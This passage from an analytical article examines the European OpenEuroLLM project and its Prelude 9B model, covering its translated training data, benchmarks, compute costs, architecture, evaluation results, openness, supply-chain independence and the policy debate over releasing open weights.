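That limits what MultiSynt can do for cultural diversity. If a developer simply pooled its Maltese text with HPLT's, more than 99 percent of the result would be translated from English. Idahl and colleagues recommend using translations alongside native text, and a developer could repeat the native pages to give them more weight. But the evidence is weakest for Maltese and Irish, which gain the most text. Only the small sentence-level programs translated into these two languages, and the team neither had speakers rate the results nor tested models trained on them. Once such text spreads online, future collections may also include it as if Maltese speakers had written it.

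### Tests that belong to the language

Hajič had planned for better tests from the start. In June 2025 he proposed to begin with standard tests and, in the longer term, to have tests for every language "in native form", which he defined as tests that people had translated or inspected by hand, including their contents. This definition is loose enough to include a careful Czech translation of an American exam. An inspector might remove a question about US law, but that wouldn't add one about Czech law.

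Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues (2025) have gone further for Czech. Their benchmark, *BenCzechMark*, has 50 tasks, mostly drawn from material originally in Czech, such as historical newspapers, school essays and transcribed speech. They collected 14 of the tasks themselves and run a public ranking to which anyone can submit a model. Hajič's LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ infrastructure helped fund the work.

Oepen and colleagues combined BenCzechMark with similar collections into 127 tasks in nine languages, then kept only those on which small models improved steadily and beat guessing. This left 26 tasks in seven languages. They had to drop Basque and Galician entirely because scores didn't rise reliably with training and the tasks may have been too hard. In the languages where developers most need guidance, a small experimental model may have learned too little for its test scores to show whether the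 training data is good or bad.

### Why build another European model?

EuroLLM already does much of what Hajič promised. Its 22-billion-parameter model, released in December 2025, covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. It was trained on about 4 trillion tokens using European public supercomputers. In the team's tests it was the strongest fully open European model overall, often outperforming the Swiss Apertus-70B, which is three times its size. The team concedes that it trails the best open-weight models. It is strongest at translation, averaging 88.9 on the FLORES test in the EU languages, compared with 88.8 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 86.0 for Qwen-3-32B.

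OpenEuroLLM can add languages that EuroLLM lacks. EuroLLM has Turkish and Ukrainian, but not Albanian, Bosnian, Georgian, Macedonian or Serbian, which are all in the translated collection, MultiSynt. This is an advantage for Hajič's aim of serving countries that want to join the EU. However, MultiSynt lacks Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, the sort of trade languages he hoped to add, all of which EuroLLM includes.

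Greater openness is a weaker reason for a second project. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*, the EuroLLM team identifies its training datasets by version and has published the examples it used for tuning. It has also released its multilingual web data and training code. OpenEuroLLM's logs and intermediate models go further, but mainly benefit researchers.

EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM do cooperate, which is the usual reply to the charge of duplication. EuroLLM drew on text from HPLT for most of its languages. OpenEuroLLM says it created its synthetic dataset with EuroLLM, and EuroLLM's André Martins co-authored the MultiSynt paper. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* presents the two as fellow initiatives.

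Sharing data saves both projects work, but it isn't a reason for each to train its own base model, which takes scarce computing time. In June 2026 the European Commission chose yet another consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official languages, as Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reported. Separate models would be easier to justify if the teams deliberately tried different tokenizers and language mixes and tested them on the same native questions, so that the next team could at least learn from a failure in Maltese, for example.

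## Computing power and the first model, Prelude 9B

By mid-2025 Hajič's consortium had text in dozens of languages but too little computing time to train a large model on it. EuroHPC allocates time on its supercomputers in GPU hours. A GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics chip, the kind of processor that does most of the arithmetic in training. In June 2025 Hajič told his audience in Poznań that the project had received 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo, in Bologna, for May to November, and 1.5 million on LUMI for its first training runs.

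Translation probably used most of the Leonardo time. EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt multilingual synthetic pre-training dataset creation and performance evaluation* describes a six-month allocation in which the MultiSynt team generated trillions of tokens. The team's large translation models used 3.1 million GPU hours, almost exactly the size of the Leonardo grant.

In December 2025 the project received a much larger grant of more than 10 million GPU hours across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. OpenEuroLLM (2025) described itself as the first AI project to get strategic access to several EuroHPC centres. For comparison, the EuroLLM team has a grant of 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER, according to the University of Edinburgh. Hajič said the new grant would let OpenEuroLLM continue towards its goals, but three months later he said significant challenges remained, "especially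 in securing more compute for creating the final models".

### What the training cost

Prelude's cost gives an idea of how far 10 million GPU hours go. The model has 9.095 billion weights, and the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. A standard A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the usual precision for training. In practice it does far fewer, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. If it reached 40 percent of its top speed, the rule of six operations per weight per token gives:

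- 6 × (9.095 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations in total;
- 5.5 × 10²³ ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁹ seconds on one chip, or 1.2 million GPU hours;
- 1.2 million GPU hours ÷ 1,024 chips ≈ 1,200 hours, or about seven weeks.

The 40 percent figure is an assumption. At 30 percent, the run would have taken 1.6 million GPU hours and more than nine weeks. Either way, a single successful run needed less than a sixth of the December grant. The consortium seems to have used roughly two to two and a half times as much computing time translating text for MultiSynt as training Prelude.

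The consortium plans a model with 32 billion weights next. OpenEuroLLM describes it as "in its opening bars" and gives neither a date nor a number of training tokens. The cost depends heavily on the number of tokens, as the table shows, assuming the same chips running at the same speed.

| Training tokens for a 32B model | GPU hours | Time on 1,024 A100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion, as for EuroLLM-22B | 1.7 million | 10 weeks |
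| 10 trillion, as for Prelude | 4.3 million | 25 weeks |
| 35 trillion, the same number per weight as for Prelude | 15 million | 87 weeks |

The grant would therefore cover one 32B run on as much text as Prelude had, with more than half left for experiments, failed runs and tuning. It would not cover the largest run in the table if that run used A100s. These estimates are rough because the newer Nvidia chips in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 can do about three times as much per hour as an A100. Hajič's complaint in March 2026 makes most sense if he wanted several final models, or one trained on far more text than Prelude.

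More computing time may come from the "gigafactories", the large AI computing centres the EU wants to build. Czechia is bidding for one in Prague, as Czech Radio's *Česko chce AI Gigafactory, ve hře je i jazykový model* (2026) reported in September. The project would cost about 100 billion crowns, more than a hundred times OpenEuroLLM's whole budget. Private companies would pay most of it, so a research consortium could not count on free access.

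### Late, but not because of the training

The 18 months planned for a first version ended in August or September 2026, depending on whether one counts from the start of the project or the Prague meeting. In March 2026 the consortium still planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer". Prelude came out on 2 December.

If the main run took seven to nine weeks, it accounted for only a small part of the 22 months that had passed since the project began. The consortium first had to obtain the machine time, build the data collections and train smaller models to choose between designs. Each of the 2-billion-parameter models it trained to compare language mixes needed nearly a tenth as much computation as Prelude.

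Expats.cz reported a three-year timeline for the final version, and the project ends in January 2028. A 25-week run starting in December 2026 would end around the start of June 2027, leaving almost eight months for tuning and testing. This is feasible if the consortium gets 1,024 chips for half a year without long interruptions.

### A Chinese design with a European vocabulary

Prelude's design closely follows that of Qwen 3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, and it has 36 layers. The consortium trained the weights from scratch, so Prelude did not inherit anything that Alibaba's models had learned.

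The consortium uses its own tokenizer, which has 262,144 entries chosen for European languages. In a test on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages, it averaged 2.12 tokens per word, compared with 2.31 for a version half the size, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). If Czech and Finnish are close to the average, users of those languages can fit about 9 percent more text into the same number of tokens than with the smaller version.

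This saving makes the model larger, because Prelude stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for every token in its vocabulary, one for reading the token and one for writing it. According to a page that OpenEuroLLM published during training, these lists form two tables of about 1.07 billion weights each, so the vocabulary takes up almost a quarter of the model. With the smaller tokenizer, the same design would have about 8 billion weights, which may be why the consortium spoke of an 8B model in March and released a 9B one in December.

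The model is still small enough for a small company to run in its own office, as Hajič's colleagues had promised. Its weights take up about 18 gigabytes and can fit on a single graphics card, whereas those of a 32B model would take up about 64 gigabytes at the same precision.

Prelude accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once, but the consortium did most of the training on stretches of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 1,900 words, and extended the limit afterwards. GeekRadar points out that a model that accepts a whole book may not find the right sentence in it.

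### Four-fifths English, mathematics and code

OpenEuroLLM advertises Prelude's training data as a mix "with a European soul". About 80 percent of it is English text, mathematics and program code, according to the release announcement. The remaining 20 percent, about 2 trillion tokens, covers all the other languages. The project's page for the model is less precise and gives the 80 percent as English alone.

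The project's announcement gives the number of languages as 35, while the model's page gives it as 36, including English. The data files divide these languages into 41 codes, for example by separating the two written standards of Norwegian. By either count, the consortium has kept Hajič's promise of at least 32 languages, including all the official EU languages, but fell just short of the 37 he was planning for in June 2025.

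If 34 languages shared the 2 trillion tokens equally, each would have about 59 billion. That is realistic for Czech, since HPLT 3.0 contains more than twice as much. But HPLT 3.0 has only about a billion tokens of Maltese, so the consortium would have had to take nearly all the Maltese text from MultiSynt's translations or repeat the same pages dozens of times. The real amounts must therefore differ greatly between languages, or some languages depend almost entirely on translated text. OpenEuroLLM documents the number of tokens per language alongside the training data, so speakers of a small language can check how much of it was used to train the model.

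The large English share is defensible, even in a project that Hajič justified with Europe's languages. Two trillion tokens is half the size of EuroLLM-22B's entire training text, and the Bulgarian experiments described above show why the absolute amount matters as well as the percentage. Mathematics and code are also useful in every language. However, a model that learned most of its facts from English pages will probably answer questions about American courts better than questions about Slovenian ones. Expats.cz reported in 2025 that Hajič wanted the model to adapt to the cultural context of each country, and an 80 percent share for English, mathematics and code makes that harder.

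### How good it is

OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude is consistently among the strongest of the open models it compared on multilingual tests. These tests include Belebele's reading questions, MultiBLiMP's pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, and INCLUDE, which draws on real exams in many languages. In English, the consortium claims only that Prelude is "broadly competitive" with other fully open models of similar size. It also ran more detailed tests in German, Norwegian and Finnish.

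Patrick Cornelißen of the German website KIberblick reviewed the graphs that OpenEuroLLM published with the model. Prelude's average score on the German tests was higher than that of every other fully open model in the comparison, including EuroLLM 1.5 9B, the Swiss Apertus 8B and the American Olmo 3 7B. It also beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It was clearly behind Qwen3.5 9B, a newer Chinese model of the same size, but matched or beat it on some tests, such as CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a text. Averaged across languages, Prelude and Qwen scored about the same.

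The consortium ran these tests itself and did not specifically check the German ones for overlap with its training data. A model might have memorised the answers to any test questions it was trained on. Rival models could have the same advantage, so it's unclear which models this favours. The English results are more reliable in this respect because the consortium removed overlapping material. All the scores are for base models, so they are weak evidence of how well a tuned Prelude would answer a citizen's question about a pension.

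This is a good result for a public project's first attempt. Hajič argued for models that outsiders can inspect completely, and Prelude appears to be the best of those in German at its size. A company that only wants the best German from a model of this size would still choose Qwen3.5 9B, since it can download those weights too.

Hajič's hope of competing with the models available in early 2028 was more ambitious. Prelude already trails one model of its own size in one of Europe's best-supplied languages, so the 32B model will have to do much better for him to be right. More money would help but may not be enough. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral's trillion-weight model best outside the United States and China, but that it scored below open models from four Chinese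 companies.

Lukáš Kačena, the Czech government's commissioner for AI, has set a lower standard. A Czech Radio headline from September 2026 summed up his view of a Czech language model as "it need not be top-class, but ours". This fits the sovereignty argument, because Europeans could fall back on a slightly weaker model that they can rebuild if they lost access to a better one. But quality still matters. If a tax office gets wrong answers from a model, taxpayers gain nothing from the model being European. Officials can only find out whether a model is good enough for their work by testing a tuned version on that work.

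### What was missing from a "fully open" release

In June 2025 Hajič promised open source "in full", including "fully inspectable data". The consortium released most of this with Prelude, but had not yet published the data for the last phase of training.

The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the weights, stayed constant for most of the run and then fell steadily over the last 20 percent, about 2 trillion tokens. Developers often save their best material for a final phase like this, because later training is less likely to overwrite its effects. The consortium published versions of the model from before and after this phase, so researchers can measure what changed. They cannot yet see which texts caused the change or repeat the whole run. On 4 December, two days after the release, GeekRadar reported that the data was still in preparation.

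The release also lacked an instruction-tuned version. The consortium promised one that day "in the next few weeks". Until it is available, Prelude is mainly useful to researchers and to companies that can do their own tuning.

The European Open Source AI Index will probably assess Prelude, which was released after the index's last update in August 2026. The index grades models on criteria such as whether the developer has published the data, weights, training code and documentation. It lists the data and weights of the tuned model separately from those of the base model, so Prelude could not yet get full marks.

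Even with these gaps, Prelude is far more open than a model released with only its weights. The consortium saved a copy of the model roughly every 20 billion tokens during training. If the finished model gets a Norwegian town's name wrong, a researcher can go back through the copies to find when the mistake first appeared.

### How independent Prelude is

"European model" can refer to the computer, the design or the finished weights, and Prelude is European in some of these respects only.

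| Part | Where it came from | What a foreign government or company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | Leonardo, in Italy, supplied by the French company Bull | Withhold spare parts |
| Chips | Nvidia and Intel, United States | Refuse to supply the next machine |
| Training software | Partly Nvidia's Megatron, which is open source | Stop publishing new versions |
| Design | Close to Qwen 3, China | Nothing, as the design is public |
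| Training data | HPLT and MultiSynt, plus collections from Nvidia, the American institute Ai2 and others | Stop publishing new collections |
| Weights | Trained by the consortium | Nothing, once users have downloaded them |
| Distribution | Hugging Face and GitHub, both American companies | Remove the files, which others could host |

The chips are the weakest point. Sedlák reports that Bull will also build AI servers in the Czech city of Pardubice, but servers assembled in Europe still use foreign processors. The consortium spreads its work over several supercomputers to avoid depending on one, and LUMI uses chips from AMD instead of Nvidia. AMD is also an American company, so this protects the project from a shortage at one supplier but not from a decision by the US government.

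The Chinese design matters much less. Alibaba cannot take back a published design, and the consortium could use another one for its next model. The foreign data falls between the two in importance. European copies will remain, but a model for 2028 needs text from 2027, and somebody has to collect it. Hajič's earlier work on HPLT helps because it gave European groups the tools and experience to collect it themselves.

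Prelude therefore makes Europe much more independent in using and changing a model than in training the next one. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to Europe, a hospital in Brno could keep using Prelude, but the consortium would have to train any new model on the machines it already had.

### The safety objection

Publishing the weights also means giving up control over them. Prelude's base model does not refuse requests, so someone could use it to write Latvian text for a fraud without getting around any safeguards. If the consortium later discovered a dangerous ability, it could delete its own files but not the copies on other people's computers. Within two days of the release, other users had put modified versions on Hugging Face.

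OpenEuroLLM advises against using the base model as a chatbot or relying on it for high-stakes decisions. It also warns users not to mistake fluency for accuracy and says that Prelude performs best in languages with plenty of data. These cautions matter in smaller languages, where a wrong answer may sound convincing and there are fewer tests to reveal it.

The planned tuned version will help people who use the model in good faith. It will do little against deliberate misuse, since the base model will remain available and anyone with modest equipment can train a tuned model to stop refusing.

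At Prelude's size, the added danger is probably small. Qwen3.5 9B is at least as capable on average and was already public, so a criminal gains little from Prelude, except perhaps in a language that other models write badly. The objection will be stronger for the 32B model, and the consortium should test that model for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights, while it can still decide not to. OpenEuroLLM's website lists AI safety evaluations among its goals.

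Hajič did not address the objection in his slides of June 2025 or in his statements on computing time in December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2025 he said the consortium would release models "based on evaluation results". He could apply that rule to safety, but the tests he listed concerned model quality and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.
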